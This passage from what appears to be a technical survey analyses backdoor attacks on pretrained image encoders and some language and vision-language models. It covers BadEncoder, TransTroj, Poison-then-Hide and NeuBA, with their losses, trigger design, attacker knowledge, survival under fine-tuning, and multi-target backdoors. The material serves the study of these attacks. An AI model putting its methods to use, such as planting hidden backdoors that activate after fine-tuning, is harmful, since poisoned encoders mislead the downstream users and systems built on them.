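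In the earlier two-dimensional example, the clean encoder placed the truck at (1, 0) and the horse with a white square at (0, 1). BadEncoder had to move the horse the whole distance by changing weights. An optimised trigger might move the horse to (0.8, 0.6) before any weights change, giving it a similarity of 0.8 to the truck, so the weight changes would only have to cover the remaining distance. Even if fine-tuning reversed all of those changes, the triggered horse would still be closer to the truck than to the clean horse, provided the encoder still recognised trucks in roughly the same way.

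Wang and colleagues go further and say that fine-tuning leaves pre-indistinguishability unchanged. This is true of the clean encoder, because nobody retrains it. But fine-tuning does change the user's encoder, and they offer experiments, not a proof, that the similarity survives there. They used TransTroj to attack three networks pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned each one fully on six tasks, and repeated the process with BadEncoder. In each pair of figures below, BadEncoder's ASR comes first and TransTroj's second.

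| User's task | ResNet-18 | VGG-11 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | 9.81% / 100% | 9.64% / 99.51% | 0.09% / 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 classes) | 1.12% / 100% | 3.81% / 100% | 0.41% / 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 5.75% / 100% | 5.71% / 94.03% | 0.25% / 100% |
| Caltech 101 (objects) | 1.04% / 98.68% | 58.99% / 93.95% | 0.06% / 99.36% |
| Caltech 256 (objects) | 26.87% / 98.79% | 33.59% / 91.47% | 0.07% / 99.80% |
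| Oxford-IIIT Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 81.28% / 99.73% | 75.14% / 99.07% | 0.11% / 100% |

A fourth model, CLIP, gave between 98.85% and 100% on the three of these tasks it was tested on. TransTroj changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in 15 of the 18 combinations in the table. The largest losses were about 3.5 points, on the pet photographs with VGG-11 and ViT-B/16.

TransTroj's success rate also stayed steady during fine-tuning. Its biggest drop with ResNet-18 was on Caltech 101, from 99.71% after the first pass through the user's data to 98.68% at the end. NeuBA, another attack in the comparison, fell from 97.33% to 46.32% on Caltech 256 partway through training, so a test that stopped early would have made it look durable.

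The BadEncoder figures only partly support Sha and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning removes the backdoor. The attack kept an ASR of 75% or more on pet photographs with two of the three networks. That dataset has only 3,680 training images, compared with 50,000 in each CIFAR set, so fine-tuning made far fewer changes to the weights. Dataset size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Caltech 101 is also small and the ASR with ResNet-18 was 1.04% there. The ViT-B/16 figures may not show that fine-tuning removed the backdoor, because Wang and colleagues do not give BadEncoder's success rate before fine-tuning and the attack may never have worked on that network.

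To test whether the optimised trigger was necessary, they replaced it with other patterns and kept the rest of the method the same, using ResNet-18 with sunflowers as the target. A patch gave an ASR of 68.84% on CIFAR-100 but 6.29% on Caltech 256, while a pattern of faint stripes gave 1.43% on CIFAR-100 and 74.69% on Caltech 256. Only the optimised trigger worked on all three tasks they tried, with an ASR of at least 98.68% on each. Weakening this trigger by reducing the largest permitted change from 10 to 3 substantially lowered the ASR on Caltech 256.

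Wang and colleagues omit an important comparison, the ASR of the optimised trigger on a classifier fine-tuned from the clean encoder. They designed the trigger to mislead that encoder, so it might sometimes fool the classifier without any backdoor. An outsider who never supplied an encoder could then achieve part of the same effect. Their results show that the trigger and the altered weights together still work after fine-tuning, but not how much the altered weights contribute. The main results are also single values with no measure of variation between runs, although the pattern is consistent across 18 combinations.

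### Poison-then-Hide: a backdoor that fine-tuning activates

An encoder altered by BadEncoder or TransTroj already responds to the trigger when the user downloads it, so a careful user might find the backdoor. Jin and colleagues designed Poison-then-Hide so that the trigger has little effect at release and starts to work after the user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. The attacker needs labelled images from a task like the user's, so they have to guess roughly what that task will be.

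The attack has three stages:

1. **Finding the trigger.** The attacker plays the part of the user by fine-tuning several copies of the clean model on the attacker's own images. The attacker then searches for a faint pattern that makes these copies choose the target class but does not have this effect on the original model.
2. **Poisoning the encoder.** The attacker trains the model to classify clean images correctly and to give triggered images the target label. Two further loss terms keep its weights and its behaviour on the original task close to those of the clean model.
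3. **Hiding the backdoor.** The attacker continues training with a penalty on triggered images, equal to max(0, m + z_target − z_other). Here z_target is the model's score for the target class, z_other is its highest score for any other class, and m is a fixed margin. The penalty reaches zero once the target trails another class by at least m.

Jin and colleagues compared the attack with earlier ones with the same aim, including FAB and Hibernated Backdoor. The user's images came from the same source as the attacker's, but the two sets did not overlap. The figures below are averages over five runs with different random seeds, followed by the 95% confidence interval. The last column leaves out NeuBA, which has no target class and whose score counts any wrong answer.

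| User's task and model | ASR at release | ASR after fine-tuning | Best rival after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 7.24% ± 13.84 | 54.10% ± 2.29 | 53.81% ± 5.44 (Hibernated) |
| RESISC, ResNet50 | 0.01% ± 0.01 | 87.05% ± 1.67 | 22.40% ± 9.21 (FAB) |
| RESISC, CLIP | 6.11% ± 7.80 | 60.41% ± 15.05 | 2.10% ± 0.02 (Hibernated) |
| Camelyon17, ResNet50 | 57.63% ± 21.46 | 97.78% ± 1.57 | 97.42% ± 0.73 (FAB) |
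| Camelyon17, CLIP | 12.90% ± 6.83 | 73.30% ± 8.61 | 59.88% ± 4.21 (FAB) |

The attack's advantage on RESISC is far larger than the variation between seeds. With ResNet50, the attack made the fine-tuned model label 87.05% of triggered scenes "parking lot", compared with 22.40% for the best rival attack. The rivals did about as well on SVHN, and on Camelyon17 with ResNet50. The Camelyon17 figures are also inflated because about half of its tissue images already belong to the target class, "no tumour". The 73.30% for CLIP therefore corresponds to a changed answer on slightly under half of the tumour images.

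The low rates at release are weaker evidence of concealment than they seem. Before fine-tuning, the hidden ResNet50 classified only 2.09% of clean RESISC images correctly, no better than guessing among 45 classes. The other hidden models also performed at about chance or worse on the user's task. A model that cannot yet recognise a parking lot might rarely classify a triggered image as one, even if the image's embedding still contained traces of the backdoor.

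The backdoor seems to survive fine-tuning mainly because of the first two stages, not the hiding stage. When Jin and colleagues set the weight of the hiding penalty to zero in the SVHN experiment, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 52.35%, compared with 59.21% at the usual weight.

They also derive a condition under which the backdoor is certain to activate. Let d be the initial distance between the user's weights and those of one of the attacker's simulated users, and let ρ be the largest difference between their training gradients. If c limits how quickly the gradient can change and η is the learning rate, the distance after T steps is at most

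(1 + ηc)^T · d + (ρ/c) · ((1 + ηc)^T − 1)

If the simulated model's margin for the target class is large enough to outweigh this distance, the user's model will predict that class too. But the bound grows very quickly. With ηc at 0.01, 1,000 steps multiply the initial distance by about 21,000, so the guarantee is useful only for short training runs or extremely accurate simulations. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound doesn't explain why fine-tuning reactivates the backdoor.

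### Learning the user's task along with the backdoor

Experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. In the poisoning stage on RESISC, the model learns the backdoor much sooner than the task, and its attack success rate (ASR) passes 90% while its clean accuracy is still near 20%. They saved versions of the model at different levels of clean accuracy, all with a strong backdoor, and fine-tuned each one. Versions that had learned the task better tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.541.

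They suggest that the backdoor comes to rely on the same features as the task. Fine-tuning has to preserve those features, so it is less likely to destroy the backdoor. This fits the general account of forgetting, but the correlation is not strong and has another possible cause. The more accurate versions had usually also been trained longer on triggered images, which might have made their backdoors more durable in a way that the ASR before fine-tuning did not reflect.

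Learning the task before release does not ensure a high ASR after fine-tuning. Hibernated Backdoor reached 68.12% clean accuracy on RESISC before release, but its ASR after fine-tuning was only 12.30%. The trigger also matters. When Jin and colleagues replaced their trigger with random noise, a wave pattern or the Latent attack's trigger, poisoning could still produce a high ASR, but fine-tuning largely erased it. In the SVHN experiments, a trigger designed with only one simulated user was unreliable, and using more than about five brought little further benefit.

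On SVHN, the attack still had an ASR of 55.29% when the user had about 200 times as many images as the attacker. Retraining did remove the backdoor, lowering the ASR from 99.65% to 0%, when the user's data included trigger-free, correctly labeled copies of all 919 images that the attacker had poisoned. With a quarter of them, the ASR averaged 46.66%, but the runs varied so much that the confidence interval ranged from zero to about 95%. A user would be unlikely to have these images except by chance.

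Many users now adapt large models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Jin and colleagues tested this once, with ResNet18 on SVHN. The user trained only 2.54% of the weights, and the ASR was 54.98%, almost the same as the 54.10% average under full fine-tuning. The backdoor can therefore activate under LoRA, but we can't tell from one run how often it would do so with other seeds, models or LoRA settings.

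## What the attacker must know about the user's task

The attacker alters the encoder before the user has built anything on it, and so can only guess what the user will build. Poison-then-Hide requires a good guess. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao, et al., 2021) describes an attack called NeuBA that requires no guess, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the user's system will give. BadEncoder and TransTroj require more knowledge of the user's task than NeuBA but less than Poison-then-Hide.

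### Four kinds of knowledge

Suppose an attacker wants a car's camera to mistake marked objects for stop signs. The attacker may know the task, including roughly which categories of traffic signs the user will sort images into, or may know only that the categories will include the target class, stop signs. Knowing the target class doesn't guarantee having example images of it. Anyone can find a photograph of a stop sign, but pictures of a flaw that occurs only in one factory's products are hard to find, even for someone who knows that the factory looks for it. The attacker may also know something about the user's data or training method, such as which layers the user will retrain.

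| Attack | Task | Target class | Images of the target class | User's data and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Only that it includes the target class | Yes | At least one that the user's classifier will recognise | Not needed, but works best if the user freezes the encoder |
| TransTroj | Only that it includes the target class | Yes | Ten by default | Not needed |
| Latent | Yes | Yes | Labelled images of this class and of others | Which layers the user will freeze |
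| Poison-then-Hide | Roughly | Yes | Labelled images of this class and of others | Images that look like the user's, and a rough imitation of the training |
| NeuBA | No | No, and the attacker cannot choose it | None | Not needed |

None of these attackers needs the user's actual images. Zhang and colleagues use a coarser scale, in which a "white-box" attacker has all of the task knowledge, a "black-box" attacker has none, and a "grey-box" attacker has some, such as a few samples. The grey-box category is too broad to be of much use here, because it would include both someone with one photograph of a truck and someone with 3,000 labelled house numbers.

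### Why one truck photograph works and another fails

BadEncoder makes an encoder give images containing the attacker's trigger nearly the same embedding as a reference image. For a user whose task was classifying STL10 images, Jia and colleagues collected three photographs of trucks from the internet to use as reference images. They ran the attack with each photograph separately, then with all three together.

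| Reference image | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Truck 0 | 99.73% | 76.18% |
| Truck 1 | 11.64% | 76.10% |
| Truck 2 | 0.23% | 75.63% |
| All three | 99.24% | 75.33% |

The user's classifier recognised Truck 0 as a truck and misclassified the other two. If it mistakes the reference photograph for a car, for example, it will probably label the triggered images as cars too, even though the attacker has successfully moved their embeddings close to the reference's. The result for Truck 2 fits this explanation well. Its ASR was 0.23%, compared with 10.38% for a clean encoder, so the trigger was keeping images out of the truck class.

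The result with all three photographs is more surprising, because the classifier got two of them wrong. The loss suggests a reason. Scale the three reference embeddings r₁, r₂ and r₃ to length 1, and let v be the embedding of a triggered image, also of length 1. The average similarity that BadEncoder tries to raise is

(v·r₁ + v·r₂ + v·r₃)/3 = v·m

where m is the mean of the three. If the references stay where they are, v·m is highest when v points in the same direction as m. So the attack aims at the middle of the group, where the peculiarities of single photographs partly cancel out.

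The attack can fail even if the classifier recognises one of the reference images. Jia and colleagues conclude that recognising at least one is enough, but this need not hold beyond the three trucks they tested. Suppose a classifier labels an image "truck" if its two-dimensional embedding lies within 45 degrees of (1, 0). With references at 0, 50 and −50 degrees, the mean direction is 0 degrees and the attack succeeds, although the classifier recognises only the first reference. With references at 0, 70 and 80 degrees, the classifier again recognises only the first, but the mean direction is about 52 degrees and the attack fails.

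Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in TransTroj when the user fine-tunes the whole network. One of their dog photographs, used alone, gave an ASR of only 6.43% on CIFAR-10, again because the user's model did not recognise it as a dog. TransTroj therefore averages the embeddings of ten photographs. An attacker could also train a trial classifier on public images and discard any photograph it misclassifies. The risk of choosing a bad photograph therefore looks manageable for common objects, but more serious for classes with few public images.

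A reference image specifies a location in the embedding space, and the user's categories determine which label that location receives. If the user classifies dogs by breed, there is no "dog" class to target, and a reference photograph of a Samoyed will produce the label "Samoyed". BadVision, an attack on vision-language models, requires a target image but no target class.

### Unrelated pictures as shadow data

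Jia and colleagues also tested how much it matters if a third party cannot use the pretraining images as shadow data. They attacked an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10, using 10,000 shadow images from three sources: CIFAR10's training images, its test images (which were not used in pretraining), and Food101, a set of food photographs.

| User's task | ASR, CIFAR10 training images | ASR, CIFAR10 test images | ASR, food |
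|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.19% | 97.52% | 93.27% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.30% | 98.06% | 84.80% |
| STL10 (objects) | 99.55% | 99.43% | 98.15% |

Having the exact pretraining images made almost no difference. Food photographs weakened the attack, mainly on house numbers. The raw figures understate the drop there because a classifier built on the clean encoder already labels many images "one". Of the images not already given that label, the attack changed at least 97.3% to "one" with CIFAR10's training images, but possibly as few as 75.7% with food photographs. Clean accuracy with food photographs was within two points of the CIFAR10 runs on every task. A third party with only food photographs could therefore still make a dangerous encoder, though a less reliable one.

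When they attacked CLIP, Jia and colleagues had no access to its training pairs and used CIFAR10's tiny pictures instead.

The attacker also needs only a modest number of images, which can be downloaded in an afternoon. BadEncoder's success rate was high once the shadow data exceeded about 20% of the pretraining set, or 10,000 images. TransTroj also needed about 10,000, although its encoder was pretrained on more than a million ImageNet images, so the number of images may matter more than their share of the pretraining set.

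### NeuBA: a trigger without a target class

NeuBA dispenses with the reference image. Zhang and colleagues chose a fixed vector for each of six triggers, with the vectors far apart from one another. The triggers were chessboard patches of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner of the image. During pretraining, they minimised

L = L_PT + L_BD

where L_PT is the ordinary pretraining loss on clean images and L_BD trains the encoder to output a trigger's preset vector for any image that contains it.

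A preset vector has no class until the user trains a classifier. The classifier assigns a class to every possible embedding, so the vector will get one, but the attacker cannot choose which. The class can change even if the same user retrains on the same data, because the classifier starts from random weights. Zhang and colleagues observed this when they repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds.

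Using six triggers makes it more likely that at least one leads to the class the attacker wants. To find out which, the attacker submits an image containing only the trigger, for each trigger, and reads the system's answer. NeuBA's attacker therefore doesn't need to know anything about the task beforehand, but must be able to query the finished system at least a few times.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 on three two-class tasks: organic or recyclable waste, cats or dogs, and two kinds of traffic sign. They trained each system with five seeds and reported the best result for each class. The reported ASR was 100% for every class, and clean accuracy did not fall. But a real user normally trains once and might get a classifier that assigns all six triggers to the same class. If each trigger fell into either class at random, this would happen about 3% of the time.

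Different triggers led to the same class far more often in networks with batch-normalisation layers. In a VGG network with these layers, all six triggers led to the same class on the waste and traffic-sign tasks, so the attacker could not reach the other class. Zhang and colleagues noticed the same tendency in ResNet and suspect that these layers store the backdoor, which becomes biased when the user's images differ from the pretraining images.

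The problem is worse when the task has more classes. Six triggers can reach at most six of the 43 German traffic signs, and if they fell at random, the chance that any of them reached one particular sign would be about 13%. Wang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of CIFAR-10 images and found that none of NeuBA's preset vectors fell among those of the dog images. When they extended the attack to tasks with many classes, its ASR ranged from 56.30% to 81.95% on ViT-B/16 but only from 2.92% to 13.74% on ResNet-18. The poor result on ResNet-18 is expected, given the trouble with batch normalisation.

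### When the user's pictures look different

The attacker in Poison-then-Hide knows much more, and the attack depends on that knowledge being accurate. Jin and colleagues also tested the attack on users whose images came from a different source than the attacker's.

In one test, the attacker used aerial scenes from RESISC and the user fine-tuned on UC Merced, another collection of aerial scenes. Both include the target class, "parking lot". By three measures of distance between embeddings, the two collections were about three to eleven times as far apart as two halves of RESISC. The attack still worked, with a flip rate of 87.46% on ResNet50, against 17.93% for the best competing targeted attack. The rate was lower on CLIP (48.91%) and DINOv2 (39.74%), but no competing attack exceeded 5.29% on either.

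Noise weakened the attack much faster than the classifier. At a moderate level of added noise, accuracy on UC Merced fell from 89.50% to 74.13%, while the attack success rate fell from 93.88% to 36.27%.

The test on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, was easier for the attacker because the attacker's images came from the same collection as the user's. The user fine-tuned on images from three hospitals, and the researchers measured the attack on images from a fourth, so the main change was between the user's training images and the test images. With ResNet50, the flip rate was 71.81%, against 63.26% for the best competing targeted attack, a much smaller advantage than on UC Merced. With CLIP, the advantage was not statistically clear, even after ten paired runs.

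The attack failed when the attacker used house numbers from SVHN and the user had the handwritten digits of MNIST. The attacker had the task and its ten classes exactly right, and only the look of the pictures had changed. Jin and colleagues took five altered encoders with the digit two as the target and tested each in three ways:

| User fine-tunes on | Test images | Clean accuracy | Flip rate |
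|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | SVHN | 97.37% | 45.22% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 89.18% | 1.07% |
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.39% | 0.04% |

The middle row is the most informative because it uses the same fine-tuned models as the first row. The backdoor was still in their weights, but the trigger had almost no effect on handwritten digits. The attack failed even without retraining on MNIST, so retraining cannot be the main cause of the failure. The first row is only a reference point, since the user's SVHN images there included the attacker's, but this overlap hardly matters when the flip rate falls to about 1%.

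The results on UC Merced and MNIST show that the attack still works when the two sets of images differ somewhat, but not when they differ too much. Two pairs of datasets, attacked on different networks, are too few to determine how much difference the attack can tolerate.

On SVHN, giving the attacker 73,000 images of the same kind instead of 3,000 did not raise the ASR. How well the attacker imitated the user's training mattered more. The ASR fell to 25.75% when Jin and colleagues stopped training the simulated users after 250 steps, and was 38.26% when they trained them on a tenth of SVHN. But it was 58.09% in a single run where some simulated users had a different optimiser and some retrained only part of the network, about as good as the standard method. This suggests that the attacker must train the simulated users properly but need not know the user's exact recipe.

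### Two meanings of "task-agnostic"

Researchers disagree about whether BadEncoder's attacker needs to know the user's task. In a table comparing earlier attacks, Wang and colleagues list BadEncoder as "task-agnostic" and as needing no prior knowledge. They list the Latent attack and CorruptEncoder, a data-poisoning attack, as needing prior knowledge. Lv, Li and colleagues (2022) write in *SSL-WM* that BadEncoder assumes knowledge of the downstream tasks and so works only on tasks chosen in advance.

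Both descriptions fit and differ only in wording, since the attacker in BadEncoder chooses a task and a target class beforehand but never has the user's data.

Wang and colleagues call a backdoor task-agnostic if it works on any task that includes the target class. They tested TransTroj with three target classes (sunflower, leopard and kangaroo) that occur in CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256. After full fine-tuning of ResNet-18, the attack success rate was between 97.24% and 100% for all nine combinations of class and dataset. The attacker had to know that the user's task would include the target class, but not what the other classes would be or how many there would be.

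Lv and colleagues intend their method to work for any task. It is meant to let the owner of a stolen encoder prove ownership, and the owner cannot count on any particular class because the thief decides what to build with the encoder. The method trains the encoder to give all marked images similar embeddings, wherever those embeddings lie, so a classifier will tend to give the images the same label. This agreement is the owner's evidence, whichever label the classifier gives.

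By this second standard, TransTroj is no more task-agnostic than BadEncoder, since both need a target class. NeuBA meets this standard easily, though Wang and colleagues call it only "partially" task-agnostic because its preset vectors can miss the class the attacker wants. Attacks can therefore rank differently under the two meanings of "task-agnostic".

Lv and colleagues' objection may also be slightly too strong. Even on an unrelated task, a classifier might well give all of BadEncoder's triggered images the same label, which would be enough evidence for an owner. This depends on how well the trigger works on unfamiliar images. Lv and colleagues evidently took that problem seriously, because they drew their own shadow data from several collections.

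*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind TransTroj, still uses "knowledge" ambiguously. It describes the attacker as lacking knowledge of the downstream tasks, yet the attacker selects reference images for each pair of task and target class. Both can be true only if "knowledge" means knowledge of the user's data, not of the user's classes.

A company that sorts machine parts into its own categories has some protection against an attacker who wants one particular answer, because outsiders would struggle to find a reference image. It has much less protection against an attacker who would accept any wrong answer.

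## Several targets in one encoder

An attacker who cannot predict what users will build can plant several backdoors in one encoder and hope that at least one is useful. BadEncoder's loss allows for this. The attacker lists pairs of a task and a target class, such as traffic signs with "stop sign" and house numbers with "one", and gives each pair its own trigger and reference images.

### One loss for several backdoors

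Suppose there are t pairs, and pair i has the trigger eᵢ and a single reference image rᵢ. The first two loss terms become

L0 = −(1/t) · Σᵢ (average over x of s(f′(x ⊕ eᵢ), f′(rᵢ)))

L1 = −(1/t) · Σᵢ s(f′(rᵢ), f(rᵢ))

L2 and its weight λ2 stay the same. L2 does not depend on i, so a single term preserves the encoder's features for clean images, however many backdoors there are.

With three targets, averaging gives each trigger a third of the weight it would have alone, while L2 keeps its full weight. For each backdoor, this is much like tripling λ2. In the single-target tests, the attack success rate (ASR) began to fall once λ2 exceeded roughly 1. An attacker could compensate by choosing a smaller λ2.

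The loss depends on the triggers and images but not on the task, so attacking three classes in one task is the same computation as attacking one class in each of three tasks. The results can differ if two triggers collide, meaning that the encoder gives images with either trigger the same embedding. A classifier gives equal embeddings the same label, so colliding triggers cannot both produce their own target class in the same task, but they might in separate tasks. If the shared embedding lies halfway between those of a truck and a priority sign, an object classifier may still output "truck" and a traffic-sign classifier, which has no truck class, may still output "priority sign".

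An attacker can also reach several tasks with a single trigger if its target class occurs in all of them. This takes only one backdoor, so no other backdoor can interfere with it. TransTroj did this with sunflowers, leopards and kangaroos. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) did the same with CorruptEncoder, a data-poisoning attack. One trigger for "hunting dog" had an ASR of 89.9%, 92.7% and 90.4% on three tasks that included that class.

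### BadEncoder with three targets

Jia and colleagues tested three target classes in one task, then one target class in each of three tasks, using the small encoder they had trained on CIFAR10. Each trigger was a 10-by-10-pixel square with its own colour and position. The last column gives the earlier single-target result for the same class, where the trigger was always the white square.

| Test | Target | Trigger | ASR, three targets | ASR, one target |
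|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes | STL10, aeroplane | White, bottom right | 99.73% | – |
| Three classes | STL10, truck | Green, top left | 100% | 99.73% |
| Three classes | STL10, horse | Purple, centre | 99.86% | – |
| Three tasks | GTSRB, priority sign | White, bottom right | 93.35% | 98.64% |
| Three tasks | SVHN, one | Green, top left | 100% | 99.14% |
| Three tasks | STL10, truck | Purple, centre | 100% | 99.73% |

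Three backdoors can coexist in one small encoder. The three-class test is stricter than the three-task test because triggers that collided would have received the same label. If any two had collided completely, their average ASR could not have exceeded 50%. Clean accuracy on STL10 changed little, at 75.61% in the three-class test and 75.75% in the three-task test, compared with 76.14% for the clean encoder.

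The fall in ASR on traffic signs is harder to interpret. This is the fairest comparison in the table because the trigger, target class and reference image all stayed the same. The share of triggered images that missed the target rose from 1.36% to 6.65%, and GTSRB has about 12,600 test images, so chance variation in the test set cannot explain the difference. But each figure comes from one run of the attack, and a second run might have given a noticeably different ASR. Traffic signs also had the lowest ASR of the three tasks in the single-target tests, with either encoder.

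Interference between the backdoors, the weaker pull on each target, or ordinary variation between runs could have caused the fall. Repeating both attacks with several random seeds would measure the variation, and repeating the three-target attack with a smaller λ2 would test whether the weaker pull caused the fall. The small gains on SVHN and STL10 are not evidence that sharing an encoder helps, because the triggers changed too.

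In their poisoning experiments, Zhang and colleagues attacked three classes separately and then together, and did the same with three tasks. They found that CorruptEncoder still worked with several targets, but this doesn't explain BadEncoder's result on traffic signs.

### Five tasks from one TransTroj encoder

Wang and colleagues developed TransTroj, which optimises a faint trigger before altering the encoder's weights. They made five triggers, linked them to five classes in a single ResNet-18, and fine-tuned copies of that network for five tasks.

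| Task | Target class | ASR | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Leopard | 99.89% | −0.36 |
| GTSRB | Yield sign | 99.98% | +0.26 |
| Caltech 101 | Sunflower | 98.21% | −0.69 |
| Caltech 256 | Dog | 99.27% | −0.99 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Samoyed | 99.51% | −0.30 |

This test is harder than BadEncoder's in one respect, since all five backdoors had to survive the retraining of the whole network. Three of the classes were also tested as single targets on the same task, where the ASR was 0.11 points higher for leopards, 0.47 for sunflowers and 0.22 for Samoyeds. Adding targets may therefore lower the ASR slightly, but the differences are too small to be sure of without repeated runs.

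The test was also easier because each task had only one target. A Samoyed is a dog, so the "dog" and "Samoyed" triggers could have had very similar embeddings without lowering either score. A task with all five targets would have tested whether the encoder could distinguish the triggers.

### When triggers collide

The clearest evidence of collisions comes from vision-language models. *MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) poisoned the examples used to fine-tune these models so that each trigger would make the model describe a different false object. Because the attacker does not alter the image encoder, the attack can only use triggers for which the encoder already produces different outputs.

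Many triggers failed this requirement. With SIG, an older type of trigger that adds a faint striped pattern, the ASR on LLaVA-1.5 with Flickr30K photographs was 93.00% with one target, 51.10% with two and 27.93% with four. If the encoder could not distinguish the triggers at all, the average ASR would be at most 50% with two targets and 25% with four, so SIG's results are only slightly better than that. The backdoor still worked, since with four targets another 69.43% of triggered pictures produced one of the attacker's other targets.

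MTAttack avoids this by optimising the triggers together. It treats clean pictures as one group and the pictures with each trigger as a separate group, and searches for triggers that keep the groups apart in the embedding space. In the same test with four targets, its ASR was 98.13%.

A malicious supplier can change the encoder as well as the triggers, and BadEncoder's L0 already discourages different triggers from sharing an embedding. If two reference images have perpendicular embeddings, the best shared embedding for their triggers is 45 degrees from each, with a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to both. Separating the triggers allows both similarities to reach 1. Squares of different colours in different places are also much easier to distinguish than faint stripes, which probably helped in the three-class test.

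### How many targets might fit

Experiments on image encoders have tested up to three backdoors in one encoder for BadEncoder, five for TransTroj and six for NeuBA, whose attacker cannot choose the targets. These experiments do not establish a limit on how many backdoors one encoder can hold.

Trigger recognition seems more likely than embedding space to limit how many targets one encoder can hold. The altered encoder must recognise each trigger on any picture and tell it from all the others, using weights that it also needs for ordinary pictures. The embedding space is unlikely to fill up first, because every target is a class that the clean encoder already recognises, and a good encoder can separate most of ImageNet's thousand classes.

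Other kinds of model have held many more backdoors. *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) reports putting up to ten in one image generator, which only slightly reduced the attack's effectiveness and the model's normal performance. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) targeted all 1,000 ImageNet classes by poisoning the labelled training data of an ordinary classifier.

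The trigger is a patch of 30 black or white squares that represent a code for the target class. The codes are based on 30 features extracted from another network. A class gets a 1 for each feature on which its average is above the average for all classes, and a 0 otherwise. Similar classes therefore have similar codes, so learning one trigger helps the network learn others. With 5,000 poisoned images, the average attack success rate was 95.5%, compared with 2.1% when every class had an unrelated random pattern.

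The shared features also caused collisions. With 8,000 poisoned images, the random patterns reached 100% while the codes stayed at 95.7%, because 30 squares were too few to give every class a different code.

Schneider and colleagues then raised the number of classes further, and the ASR fell from 99.73% with 2,000 classes to 91.75% with 4,000 and 47.31% with 6,000. They used 12,000 poisoned images each time, so the number per class fell from six to two. The ASR may have dropped because the network saw too few examples of each trigger, rather than because it reached a limit on capacity. A supplier could make as many poisoned images as they liked, but one attacking an encoder in BadEncoder's way would also need a usable reference image for every class. Schneider and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch, so their results don't show how many backdoors an encoder would hold.

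*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) tested preset outputs like NeuBA's on language models, with eight or nine triggers. The triggers reached a smaller share of the classes in tasks with more classes. Spreading the preset outputs evenly and doubling the number of triggers both helped. Zhang and colleagues, who designed NeuBA, suggested combining a few triggers to reach many classes, but left this for future work.

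Extra backdoors also give a scanner more to find. If a scanner has a 10% chance of finding each backdoor, and these chances are independent, it has a 41% chance of finding at least one of five. Finding one is enough for a user to reject the encoder, but a user who wants to repair it has to remove them all. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) describes an attack on classifiers that gives each target class several triggers, any of which works alone, so the defender has to disable every trigger.

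### Tasks the attacker did not choose

An encoder with a backdoor for trucks may end up in a system that classifies plants. The encoder gives all triggered pictures nearly the same embedding as the truck, so the plant classifier would tend to give them all the same answer. An encoder with three triggers could lead to up to three such answers.

Tests of ASR rarely reveal this. When a user's dataset lacked the target class, *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* added images of that class from the pretraining data before measuring ASR. Jia and colleagues checked clean accuracy on tasks they had not targeted, which involves only images without the trigger.

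Most of the direct evidence comes from language models. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in four of them, including BERT and GPT-2, then trained classifiers on top for unrelated tasks. They backdoored one BERT model to classify film reviews as negative when the word "Trump" appeared. When they reused that model to sort encyclopaedia entries into 14 categories, it labelled 99.88% of entries containing the trigger as "animal", compared with 6.09% of clean ones. The effect varied widely between models and triggers, and was sometimes almost absent.

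In their one test on images, the same researchers planted a backdoor in a ResNet18 classifier trained on CIFAR10 and reused the network to classify house numbers. The trigger raised the share of images classified as nine from 4.21% to 42.88%, and almost none were classified as zero. With BERT, the answers had collapsed into one class, but here the digits one, three and seven each still accounted for about 14% or 15%. The trigger may also have hidden parts of some digits, and the comparison does not include a clean network given the same triggered images. The test is therefore weak evidence about encoders, especially because the network learned its backdoor from labelled images and not through a loss like BadEncoder's.

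These side effects let an attacker disrupt systems they didn't plan to target, but they could also expose the backdoor to a user who notices that one word or mark always produces the same odd answer. Zhang and colleagues suppressed them in language models by also training on four other tasks while planting the backdoor, inserting the trigger into the text but keeping the correct labels. They compared the model's answers with and without the trigger on tasks it had not seen, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions of answers are identical. For BERT on shopping listings, the divergence fell from 0.9641 to 0.0010, while the ASR on film reviews stayed at 99.75%.

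BadEncoder would need a different loss for the plant classifier to give correct answers for triggered pictures. The classifier can only do so if the embeddings of those pictures still contain information about the plants, and L0 decreases when the encoder removes that information.

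## Tests on CLIP and on vision-language models

Jia and colleagues also used BadEncoder on OpenAI's CLIP, altering its image encoder but not its text encoder. They kept most of the settings from their attack on Google's encoder but made the learning rate a hundred times smaller. They tested the altered encoder with classifiers trained on its embeddings and with zero-shot classification.

| Classifier | Task | Target class | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, altered encoder | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
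|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | GTSRB | Priority sign | 5.37% | 99.33% | 82.36% | 82.14% |
| Trained | STL10 | Truck | 10.00% | 99.81% | 97.09% | 96.69% |
| Trained | SVHN | One | 20.79% | 99.99% | 70.60% | 70.27% |
| Zero-shot | GTSRB | Stop sign | 1.96% | 99.82% | 29.83% | 29.84% |
| Zero-shot | STL10 | Truck | 10.08% | 99.96% | 94.60% | 92.80% |
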